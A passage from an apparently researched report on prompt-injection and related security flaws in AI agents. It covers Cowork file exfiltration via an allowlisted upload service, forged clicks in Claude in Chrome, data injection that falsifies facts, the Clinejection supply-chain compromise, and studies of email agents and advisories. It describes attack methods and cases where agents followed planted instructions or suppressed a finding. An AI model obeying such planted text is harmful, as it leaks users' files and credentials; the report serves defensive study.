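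Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, but that in one respect it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. In October, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched the company's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan.

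### What the percentages measure

An attacker who can keep trying may have a much higher chance of success than one who tries once. In the coding test on the Opus 5 card, Anthropic gave an automated attacker from Gray Swan 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts worked, but at least one worked in 13 scenarios. With probes, that fell to 4 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try.

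In this coding test, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with an attacker that had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. The test therefore measures how well Opus 5 resists attacks developed against its predecessors, and attacks tuned to Opus 5 may differ.

The attack success rate also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding test. When the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that used the coding figure to judge a browser agent would have greatly underestimated the risk.

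A new set of attacks can change the result even for the same model and task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired its first browser test after its newest models reached a 0% attack success rate. When it ran Opus 4.5 on the current test, with the best safeguards available in November 2025, attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% in the November test. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the model and graded the results, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

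The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* went further than this evidence supports. Anthropic described injection as a "moving target", and in the newer test its model Fable 5 still had a 0.3% attack success rate with safeguards. The company checked the successful attacks by hand and classed them all as low severity.

These tests measure how often a particular model and set of safeguards does what an attacker wants after the model reads a particular set of texts. They don't cover mistakes in the surrounding code, which controls who may start a task, which servers the agent may contact and whose account receives a file.

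### An approved address and an attacker's account

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Max subscribers using its Mac app. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, the company said Claude Code wrote all of it in about a week and a half.

Cowork runs the model's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's system. By default, the virtual machine can contact only the internet addresses on a short allowlist. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the allowlist is meant to stop injected instructions from sending data out.

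Two days after the launch, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, showed a way around Cowork's defences. In its example, a user connects Cowork to a folder of loan estimates and property appraisals. She then uploads a document she found online that seems to contain a "skill", a file that teaches Claude how to do a task. The document also contains instructions in tiny white text on a white background. When she asks Cowork to analyse her files using the skill, the model follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file to Anthropic's own storage service.

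The allowlist permitted that upload because Anthropic's service was on it. The hidden text also supplied a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the user's file went there. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the file contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, and Cowork never asked for approval.

PromptArmor demonstrated this attack on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. In a separate test, it made Opus 4.5 send customer records out by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious guide to connecting software. PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts it needed, so its success doesn't contradict Opus 4.5's 1.4% rate in November's browser test. It does show that one successful attack could expose customer records when the software allows data to be sent out.

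The allowlist failed for much the same reason as Copilot's, which approved Microsoft services that would contact an attacker's server. Anthropic's service didn't have to contact another server, because anyone could open an account there and the virtual machine checked only which company would receive the file, not which customer.

### The report from October

Rehberger had found this route before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, concerns the Code Interpreter in Claude's chat product, which lets the model write and run code. Anthropic had recently given Code Interpreter access to the internet. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited it to a short list of sites that mostly supply software packages, but the first address on the list belonged to Anthropic's service.

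In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a malicious document. Claude saved the user's most recent conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. Claude had refused several earlier versions of the attack, partly because the account key in the text looked suspicious.

The record of Anthropic's response is short:

- 25 October 2025: Rehberger reports the flaw through HackerOne. Anthropic closes the report about an hour later as out of scope, explaining that it considers the flaw a model safety issue.
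- 30 October: Anthropic confirms that flaws of this kind are in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Rehberger describes the mistake as a "process hiccup".
- 14 January 2026: PromptArmor writes that Anthropic has acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it.

The flaw was open for at least 81 days after the first report. Rehberger and PromptArmor don't give a date for a fix, and neither do Anthropic's warnings at Cowork's launch. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* traces the flaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Rehberger and PromptArmor both place it in the chat product.

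The first classification mattered because bounty rules commonly exclude model behaviour, and the natural repair for model behaviour is more training. Rehberger instead proposed changing the software so that code in the virtual machine could communicate only with the user's own account. He thought users might reasonably assume that the default network setting was safe. Anthropic did warn in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data to outsiders, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

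The mistaken triage decision was corrected in five days, so it doesn't explain the following eleven weeks. The public record doesn't show whether the people who built Cowork knew about the October report. Cowork was built to handle private files, and they released it with the same address on its allowlist. Repeating Rehberger's upload in a test would have revealed the problem.

### A click that the user never made

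In April 2026, LayerX, the firm that had attacked Comet through a link, found that the Claude in Chrome extension accepted commands from any script running on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Another browser extension could insert such a script and give Claude instructions as if it were the user. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed. In May, Anthropic limited these outside requests to nine fixed tasks, so another extension could no longer write its own instructions.

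Three of the nine tasks read private data: the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. The extension started a task when it detected a click on a certain page element. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension never checked the mark. Manifold Security found that another extension able to run scripts on claude.ai could create the element, forge a click on it, and start one of these tasks (The Hacker News, 2026).

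By default, Claude still asked the user to approve the task before it read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", Claude would start reading immediately, and the rating rose to 9.6. The attacker first had to take over one of the user's extensions or get the user to install a malicious one. The Hacker News explains how a forged click starts the reading, but not how the attacker would then collect the results.

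Manifold also found that the extension's side panel could take its permission setting from its own URL. A URL with the right setting would open the panel with approvals already switched off. Only the extension could create that URL, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this one.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the second report as informative, because the extension used the setting only for tasks that users had told it to run unattended. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold examined the extension's latest version, eight releases after the one it had reported, and found the relevant code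 unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed that both problems remained.

No patch was available on 14 July. Manifold said a single line of code rejecting forged clicks would fix the first problem. Users could not tell whether Anthropic was preparing a broader repair or had accepted the remaining risk. The public advice was to turn off "Act without asking" and review other extensions with access to claude.ai.

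Manifold classed the forged click as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term. The attacker supplied no text, since Anthropic had written the instructions in all nine tasks. A probe that scanned web pages for hostile wording would have found nothing, and a model that followed instructions perfectly would still have carried out the task. The attack worked whether the extension used Opus, Sonnet or Fable. To find it, a reviewer had to check how the software determined that a request came from the user.

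### False facts instead of planted orders

Another attack published in July did go through the model, but it contained no instructions that the model could refuse. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can falsify the facts an agent relies on, such as who sent a message or which button has which number.

An agent's input mixes data supplied by trusted software with data that anyone could have written. In an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. Punctuation and labels separate the two. Ordinary software finds these boundaries by following strict rules, but a language model infers them and can mistake a fake boundary for a real one.

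A stranger could send the office manager an email whose body contains what looks like the start of a second email, from her bank. The mail software correctly treats it all as one email from the stranger, but the model may treat it as two and answer the fake one as if the bank had sent it.

Choi and colleagues express the difference in a simple formula. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. In both attacks, A arrives as part of U, but it affects the model's output as if it had arrived somewhere else:

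- Instruction injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)
- Data injection: LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

With data injection, the agent continues the user's own task but uses facts the attacker has chosen.

Claude in Chrome was one of three web agents the researchers attacked in this way. It gave the model a simplified version of each page, in which every button and piece of text was numbered in order, so an attacker could predict the numbers. The researchers wrote a product review that included a fake "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent tried to click "Read More" and clicked "Buy Now" instead.

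Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking but didn't show which element it would click or why, so even a careful user couldn't tell the purchase from a harmless click. The attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gave page elements random identifiers that the attacker couldn't guess.

The same weakness affected coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An outsider's comment could appear to come from a project's maintainer, leading the agent to propose a harmful command as the maintainer's fix. In another attack, text in a proposed code change imitated the record of a check the agent had never run. In both cases the agents asked the user for approval, but they based their explanations on the false information.

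The researchers tested six models from late 2025 on 157 cases. Data injection succeeded in 31% to 43% of attempts on structured records, such as emails and calendar entries, and in 33% to 100% on web pages. They then tested defences on an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without extra defences, 0.2% of 935 ordinary instruction injections worked, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections.

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
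|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

An input classifier caught about a third of the instruction injections but none of the data injections, because nothing in the data injections resembled an order. Strict tracking worked because the software recorded the real source of each piece of data, even when the model got the source wrong. But it also stopped the agent from finishing most of its ordinary work, so few developers would accept it in that form.

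This experiment shows most clearly how a low attack success rate can mislead. A developer who tested the GPT-5.2 agent only with planted instructions would have reported a rate of 0.2%, even though almost half of the attacks in another set worked. The researchers didn't test Anthropic's newer models, so the result doesn't transfer directly to them. But the Opus 5 card describes its browser attacks only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them falsified page elements.

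The attacker must also know how an agent formats its data, which is harder to learn when the format exists only on the developer's servers. Nobody has publicly reported a real attack of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the researchers' reports, but Choi told The Hacker News that none had informed the team of a released or planned fix.

### The argument over research previews

Anthropic released Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork in stages and warned users about injection. It justified the 2025 browser pilot by arguing that internal tests can't reproduce the variety of websites people visit, the requests they make or the new attacks they may meet. A limited release, it said, would reveal real attacks that it could use to improve its models and classifiers. Anthropic thought the work was urgent because other companies were already releasing browser agents.

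To limit the risk, Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose work wasn't sensitive or critical to safety. It also blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and advised testers to begin with sites they trusted. This was a reasonable arrangement for 1,000 volunteers who had read those conditions. Anthropic says real-world monitoring has since contributed to the library of attacks it uses in training, though it doesn't say how much of the later improvement came from the pilot.

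Anthropic aimed Cowork at people who aren't developers, and its support page told them to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to people who don't program, and PromptArmor agreed. The Decoder argues that people can learn to spot phishing emails but have no comparable defence against injection. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user couldn't see the planted text, and the upload went to an address belonging to Anthropic. She could have found the attacker's key by opening the details of a command, but only if she knew what to look for.

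Anthropic also advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files. Following that advice would have reduced the damage, but PromptArmor noted that the company was encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many keep such files.

Releasing a product as a preview can justify some exposure to undiscovered attacks, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a reported flaw unfixed. Anthropic already had Rehberger's demonstration and a proposed repair when it released Cowork. Releasing it with the flaw put users' files at risk and could teach the company little new.

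By August 2026, Anthropic had made Claude in Chrome generally available on every paid plan, citing its injection defences as the reason for its confidence. The extension now approves actions it rates as safe, unless the user chooses to approve them herself. This may matter little where the old confirmation request told her almost nothing, but it makes the remaining checks more important, including a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Manifold's forged click. If that flaw remained, the classifier might treat a forged request to read her mail as her own and allow it.

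## Cline and a report that went unanswered

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs, which programmers run in a code editor or from the command line. The flaw was in a second agent that the company used for its own work. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job to their public project on GitHub. Whenever someone opened an issue (a public bug report or request), the job started Anthropic's Claude to read it and respond. Claude could also run commands on the machine that hosted the job. Fifty-eight days later, an outsider published an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

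Most of the public record comes from two accounts, one by the researcher who found the flaw (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*) and one by the company (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). They agree on the main facts, but *Clinejection* includes a warning that *Post-mortem* omits.

### From an issue title to the publishing credentials

The job copied each issue's title straight into Claude's instructions. An attacker could write a title that looked like a technical notice and included an instruction to install a helper program before continuing. The attacker would supply the program, and installing it would run its code without Claude reading it. Khan tried this on his own copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt.

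The attacker's code would start on a temporary machine. According to Rizwan, the job could read the source code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the source code. The only secret it could reach directly was the company's key for using Claude. A reviewer who checked only the job's own permissions might have rated the risk as small.

The larger risk came from GitHub's cache, where automated jobs save files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Every job on the project's main branch could use this cache, including the one that built and published a test version of Cline each night. The attacker's code couldn't overwrite saved files, but it could fill the cache until GitHub deleted them, then save altered files in their place. A month earlier, GitHub had started clearing a full cache immediately instead of once a day, which made this attack much faster. The nightly job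 would load the altered files and run them on a machine that held the credentials for publishing Cline.

Those credentials were as powerful as the ones for the main version. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension tie each credential to a publisher, so it works for all of that publisher's extensions. On npm, a public registry of software packages, Cline published the nightly and main versions of its command-line program under one name. Cline told Khan that its maintainers had to approve production releases, which reduced the exposure. A thief with the nightly credentials could have skipped that approval by publishing directly.

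The Hacker News (2026) describes the agent's permissions as excessive. To sort bug reports, Claude needed to read files and post replies, but it didn't need to run commands.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, eleven days after Cline introduced it. He used GitHub's private reporting form and wrote to the company's security address. On 8 January, after another researcher asked for help in Cline's Discord chat, Khan emailed one of Cline's developers. On 18 January, he messaged the chief executive on X. He sent a last email on 7 February and received only a support ticket number. On 9 February, 39 days after his first report, he published the flaw.

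Cline removed the agent within about 30 minutes, which shows that the fix was easy and that the 39 days passed because nobody had acted on the report. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

Other researchers had also received no response. Embrace The Red's *Cline*, from Rehberger's blog, describes flaws reported through the same GitHub form on 29 May 2025. One flaw let text planted in a file make Cline read a user's secrets and send them out in an image address, as in EchoLeak. After 35 days without a response, a public issue was opened to complain that nobody was reading security reports. Cline closed that issue the same day without discussing the flaws, and the image flaw was still unfixed after more than 90 days.

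The security firm Mindgard reported four more flaws on 27 August and rated three of them critical. According to Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), three follow-up emails went unanswered. A Cline executive replied on 29 October, 63 days after the report and one day after Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact at the company. The attacks no longer worked when Mindgard retried them, but Cline hadn't explained what it had changed, and Mindgard warned that variants might still succeed. When Khan wrote, Cline had already had evidence for seven months that its reporting channel didn't work.

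### The credential that Cline thought it had revoked

On 9 February, Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials. It succeeded with both extension stores, but on npm someone deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. When staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, it listed no active credentials, even though the exposed one still worked.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old credentials and found no unauthorised releases. Rizwan doesn't mention this warning, but Cline admitted to Khan in a message on 17 February that it should have investigated his warning instead of "treating our rotation as complete".

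At 3:26 that morning, Pacific time, someone had used the npm credential to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Plate (2026), writing for the security firm Endor Labs, observes that Cline had already set up a more trustworthy way of publishing, but the old credential still worked and bypassed it.

### The harm and the dispute over its severity

The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the computer of anyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line program. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found that only one settings file had changed. The company published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the altered one as obsolete at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. The editor extensions, which presumably account for most of the five million installs, were unaffected. Rizwan reports that nobody obtained user data.

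The number of people affected is uncertain. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, repeated a headline that gave a count of 4,000 machines, but Rizwan gives no figure to confirm this.

Cline rated the incident as low severity, and Plate also considers the overall impact low. Michael Bargury of Zenity, whose work on Comet appears above, objected that the severity was "as high as it gets". The low ratings reflect the actual damage, which was small because the intruder chose a harmless program. Bargury's objection reflects the risk that the same credential could have delivered malware to everyone who updated during those eight hours. A rating based only on the damage would give Cline little reason to treat the next exposed credential as urgent.

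### Who published it

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the attack through public records of GitHub activity. He recovered a deleted issue whose title contained an injection aimed at Cline's agent. An unknown user had opened it on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published anything.

The wording resembled that of Khan's own tests. Khan had tried the attack on a public copy of the project, where anyone could have read his test issues from 2 January. He confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently. His testing therefore probably revealed the attack before Cline had fixed the flaw. If Cline had acted on his report in the first 26 days, the leak would have done no harm.

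A day earlier, the same user had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic that invited outsiders to look for flaws. Bargury concludes that the user was probably a bug hunter and the altered release a demonstration. The program it installed was harmless, which fits that explanation, but installing software on strangers' computers goes far beyond what a bug bounty would normally permit.

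Several steps in this account are inferences. The planted issue and the altered release are on record. Khan also found suspicious failures in the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest someone had altered the shared files. But no public log shows the credential leaving Cline's systems, and the attacker deleted the files that might have explained how it happened. Khan wrote that the agent was only the most obvious way in. The person who planted the issue may have passed the credential to someone else.

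Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a different order of events, in which someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. The altered release did come out eight days after the disclosure, but Cline had removed the agent half an hour after the disclosure, so anyone who used the agent to steal the credential had almost certainly done so before its removal. Bargury's order of events is therefore more convincing.

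### Where the 58 days went

Each part of the 58 days corresponds to a process gap, a step missing from how a team builds, releases or maintains a product. During the first 11 days, only a review of the new automation could have caught the flaw, since nobody had reported it. For the next 39 days, about two-thirds of the total, someone only had to read the report. For the last eight days, Cline knew about the flaw but wrongly believed that the old credential no longer worked.

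| Process gap | When it mattered | Cline's correction |
|---|---|---|
| No review of internal automation | First 11 days | Outside firms to audit the build systems (in progress in February) |
| Excessive permissions | All 50 days the agent ran | Agent removed; any successor may only read and can't run commands |
| Storage shared with the release job | The same 50 days | Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the cache |
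| Unwatched security inbox | 39 days | Monitoring and a formal process with response deadlines (in progress in February) |
| Revocation checked on a dashboard | Last 8 days | Staff must check the credential itself; npm publishing no longer uses long-lived credentials |

A sound review in December would have avoided the whole incident, and a prompt answer to the report in January would probably have prevented the theft. After the theft, Cline could still have stopped the altered release by testing whether npm rejected the old credential.

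The corrections for permissions, storage and revocation directly address what went wrong, but the correction for the missing review is weaker. An audit can find flaws in the automation that exists at the time, but Rizwan doesn't promise that someone will review each new job before it starts. Cline added its agent in a single code change, and a similar change could create a new flaw the day after an audit.

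Cline now has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page that directs researchers to a reporting programme. *Cross the Cline* (Layani, May 2026) described a critical flaw in Cline's Kanban tool, which manages several coding agents. Any website a developer visited could connect to the tool and give the agents instructions, because the software didn't check where a connection came from. Cline fixed the flaw before the security firm Oasis published it, a better result than Khan got. Layani doesn't say when the flaw was reported, so outsiders can't calculate the response time.

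Cline had announced Kanban on 26 March, a month after the post-mortem. In July, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed a similar missing check in another Cline component, its dashboard (*CVE-2026-59723*, 2026). Cline fixed that too. These flaws suggest that the company got better at handling reports sooner than it did at reviewing new components, though two cases are weak evidence.

### What a compliance certificate covers

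Khan remarked that a company advertising its SOC 2 compliance might be expected to watch its security inbox. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, an independent auditor reports on the rules and procedures a company uses to protect a system. Companies often call the result a certification.

A Type 1 report assesses whether security controls were suitably designed on a single date. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, covers one named platform at the organisation, which evaluates AI models, as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period. The one described in *CloneOps.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Compliance* (2025) covers three months. Hawkins, writing from the perspective of a company that has both, says in *You can certifiably trust us* that Type 1 focuses on intent, while Type 2 requires the company to show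 that it does what it intended.

A Type 1 auditor could therefore approve a rule requiring staff to answer security reports and never learn whether they followed it. A Type 2 auditor would have a better chance of noticing unanswered reports, provided the rule was among the controls audited and the reports arrived during the audit period. Unlike a red team, neither auditor is hired to attack the product in search of unknown flaws. An audit report on an earlier period or a different system also doesn't cover an agent that developers add in December.

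Khan doesn't give the type, dates or scope of Cline's report. The auditor may have missed the neglected inbox or may not have been required to examine it. A customer who wants to rely on such a certificate needs to read the report behind it, starting with the description of the system.

### How common the pattern is

The security firm Aikido had described the same misconfiguration as Cline's on 4 December 2025, 17 days before Cline added its agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) cites that report and measures how widely developers use such agents. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 job files that referred to the Anthropic component Cline had used, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that referred to Google's. Many of those jobs may be safe, because the search doesn't show which ones strangers can start or which can run commands.

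To test the risk, the researchers ran real jobs in temporary GitHub projects they had created. They tried eleven attacks on five set-ups using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The set-ups were the vendors' published examples, except that the researchers changed the event that starts Google's job. Every vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one severe attack. Of 23 combinations of attack and set-up, 15 worked with at least one model.

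Anthropic's example for sorting issues was the set-up most like Cline's, since it also let any GitHub user start the agent and didn't restrict its tools. Text planted in an issue failed against it in all five runs with each of three Claude models. This doesn't contradict Khan's result, because the attacks had different goals. The researchers tried to make the agent reveal a credential or a list of private projects, whereas Khan used an issue title to make it install what looked like an ordinary tool. Five failures are also weak evidence of safety, since the researchers calculate that they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%.

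Attacks worked more often when the planted text arrived in a configuration file. Coding agents treat certain files in a project as standing instructions from its owner. An outsider can include such a file in a proposed code change, and the agent loads it before reviewing the change. In one test, the file included a statement that another team handled a certain kind of security check, and the agent failed to report a weakness it had found when the file was absent. Seven of nine models followed at least some instructions in these files, although six of the nine had refused every instruction planted in the text of an issue or proposed change. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview didn't.

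Isbarov and colleagues also compared their results with three existing benchmarks that only simulate an agent's tools. Of 69 attack routes, 14 worked on real machines. One benchmark missed 10 of those 14, and the other two missed all of them, mainly because a simulated machine doesn't contain the credentials that GitHub's software leaves on a real one. Similarly, a simulated test of Cline's agent might have shown that Claude obeyed the title, but it would have missed the path to the publishing credentials unless someone had included the shared cache in the simulation.

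The researchers then measured several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through proposed code changes:

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave GitHub's credential on the machine | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove instruction files written in Markdown | 3 | 4 |
| The three defences above together | 2 | 4 |
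| Run only for listed authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four defences | 0 | 3 |

The first defence takes a one-line change and had no downside in these tests, so the researchers recommend it for every project, with or without an AI agent. None of the attacks came through an issue or used shared storage, so the table doesn't show how well these defences would have protected Cline. The list of authors stops all nine attacks only by refusing to serve strangers, but Cline had built its agent to answer strangers' bug reports. If Cline had limited the agent to reading files and posting replies, it could still have sorted those reports, and a planted title could not have made it run the attacker's code.

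## What studies of many released products found

To learn how common a flaw is, researchers have to test many products in the same way or count many published reports. Single cases can't show this, because researchers and journalists usually pick them for a popular product or a striking flaw. One research team attacked 63 email applications with the same method, and another classified 295 public notices about flaws in software connected with language models.

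### An attack on 63 email applications

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested agents that do much the same work as the invented mail assistant. The figures here come from the paper's third version, which cites web pages accessed on 20 August 2026.

The researchers searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish code and models, for applications that connect a language model to email. They found 104 candidates and kept the 63 that they could connect to a test mailbox and run from start to finish. Fifty of these had an official web page and a public history of releases, so most were maintained products rather than abandoned demonstrations. The median application had 5,323 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, but the least popular had 23. The search covered only public code, so the sample leaves out closed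 products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The attacker in this study needs only the victim's email address. According to Wu and colleagues, the planted text in earlier attacks mostly made direct demands, such as for the user's private mail. These demands conflict with the user's request, and models often ignore them. The emails in this study contained a false technical notice, such as a warning that the mailbox was full. A second passage, written in the style of a mail administrator, explained why the attacker's chosen action would fix the problem. If the office manager asked for her morning summary, the agent might conclude that it had to forward an old invoice to a "diagnostic" address before it could finish. Like the data injection that Choi and colleagues studied, this attack gives the agent a false fact to rely on while it continues the user's task.

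Before attacking the applications, the researchers tried the method on agents they had built with four frameworks, which are ready-made code for building agents. They used six models and four goals, with 20 trials for each combination of model and goal. The attack worked in 353 of 480 trials (73.5%).

| Attacker's goal | Plain demand | False notice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steal private mail | 3.3% | 76.7% |
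| Send phishing emails to the user's contacts | 4.2% | 67.5% |
| Give the user a false answer | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| Delete mail or fill the drafts folder | 1.7% | 70.8% |

The best of nine rival methods, which used software to revise the attack repeatedly against another model, succeeded 33.1% of the time. When Wu and colleagues removed the false notice from their own emails, the success rate fell to 23.1%. Removing only the explanation lowered it to 40.4%, so the notice mattered more than the explanation built on it. The full emails succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 57.5%, and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2, at 85%. The rates may be lower for newer models.

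Ordinary mail filters would have offered little protection. Four popular spam and phishing detectors each flagged between 5% and 9% of the 120 attack emails.

The researchers then attacked the 63 applications, trying each time to steal a billing message from a mailbox of invented data. They tested every application on Gmail with all six models, then with GPT-5.2 on whichever of ten mail services the application supported. The attack eventually succeeded against every combination, after fewer than two emails on average. The paper reports 870 tests, but the Gmail tests with GPT-5.2 appear in both parts with the same 121 attempts, so there were apparently 807 different combinations.

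The researchers recorded how many emails they needed for the first success, so this 100% result is not the share of emails that worked. On Gmail they needed 696 emails for 378 successes, a rate of about 54%. A tester who sent only one email to each application could have found no flaw in nearly half of them.

Of the 63 applications, 57 could send or delete mail without asking the user. The other six required approval for sensitive actions, which would give a careful user a chance to stop a theft but not a false summary.

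Wu and colleagues also tested defences on their own agents. Four general measures, such as marking outside text or repeating the user's instructions after it, left the attack success rate between 71% and 73%. Rules that limit which tools an agent may use for a given task reduced it to 26.7%.

The researchers' own prototype defence stopped all 480 attacks. When an email reports a fault, the software checks with the mail service whether the fault exists. It also checks whether the proposed action and recipient fit the user's request, so even a real fault, such as a full mailbox, doesn't justify sending mail to a stranger. The researchers designed the defence against their own attack, and the trials don't show how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

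### Replies from 67 vendors

Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 vendors, the developers of the four frameworks and the 63 applications. All four framework developers acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the application developers did. The researchers describe the outstanding reports as under review or awaiting repair, so the lack of acknowledgment from the other 45 doesn't show that they rejected the findings.

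The reports led to 16 CVEs, but the flaws were still unfixed when the researchers published. The paper therefore omits the CVE numbers and the names of the affected vendors, which could have helped attackers find vulnerable products. As a result, readers can't tell whether their email application is affected, or check later whether its developer has fixed it. An acknowledgement and a CVE show that someone accepted the report, but users remain exposed until the developer fixes the product.

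### Weaknesses in 295 advisories

An advisory publicly reports a flaw in a software package and lists the affected versions, the severity and the type of weakness. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) collected 295 advisories from GitHub's database, all published between January 2025 and January 2026.

The researchers had to search by keyword because GitHub's advisories have no field that records whether a language model played a part. They then read the documentation of the 133 affected packages. Language models were central to 84 of these, and 16 were general tools that often appear in such systems. The remaining 33 had little to do with language models, but they accounted for only 35 advisories.

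The types of weakness come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software errors. An advisory can list more than one. These were the commonest:

| Weakness | Times listed |
|---|---|
| Code injection: outside input becomes program code | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialisation: the program rebuilds stored objects from data an attacker may have altered | 22 |
| Command injection: outside input becomes part of a command | 22 |
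| Operating-system command injection: the same error in commands to the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting: a web page runs an attacker's script in another person's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal: outside input leads the program to files it should not open | 18 |

All six are established types of weakness. About four-fifths of the flaws had a fix when Shifat and colleagues collected the data, a far better record than the email applications had. However, the comparison overstates the packages' advantage, because maintainers often wait for a fix before publishing an advisory.

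The researchers read more closely 100 advisories drawn at random from the 260 about the first two groups of packages. Two researchers separately sorted each advisory under one or more of the ten risks on OWASP's list for language-model applications, then settled their disagreements.

| OWASP risk | Advisories (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Supply chain: flaws in components, tools or models from elsewhere | 44 |
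| Excessive agency: the model can do too much | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unlimited use of computing resources | 17 |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | 12 |
| Poisoned data or models | 7 |
| Weaknesses in how the system stores and searches text as numbers | 1 |

The supply chain figure is high partly because other developers build these packages into their own products. Of the 18 advisories that involved injection, 13 also involved excessive agency, unsafe handling of output, or both. In one, an attacker's prompt influenced the values that the model passed to a tool, and the software passed them unchecked to a component that could execute commands.

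Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of coding weakness specific to language models. Their method made such a discovery unlikely, because people who write advisories choose from a catalogue of known weaknesses and would probably file an unfamiliar flaw under the closest existing entry. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that most reported flaws in this software are ones experienced reviewers already know how to find. Of the 100 advisories, 82 didn't involve prompt injection.

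None of the 100 reports concerned a leaked system prompt. Yang and colleagues had made most of the applications they tested reveal their system prompts, so such leaks are probably underreported to GitHub rather than rare.

### Old flaws with a new way in

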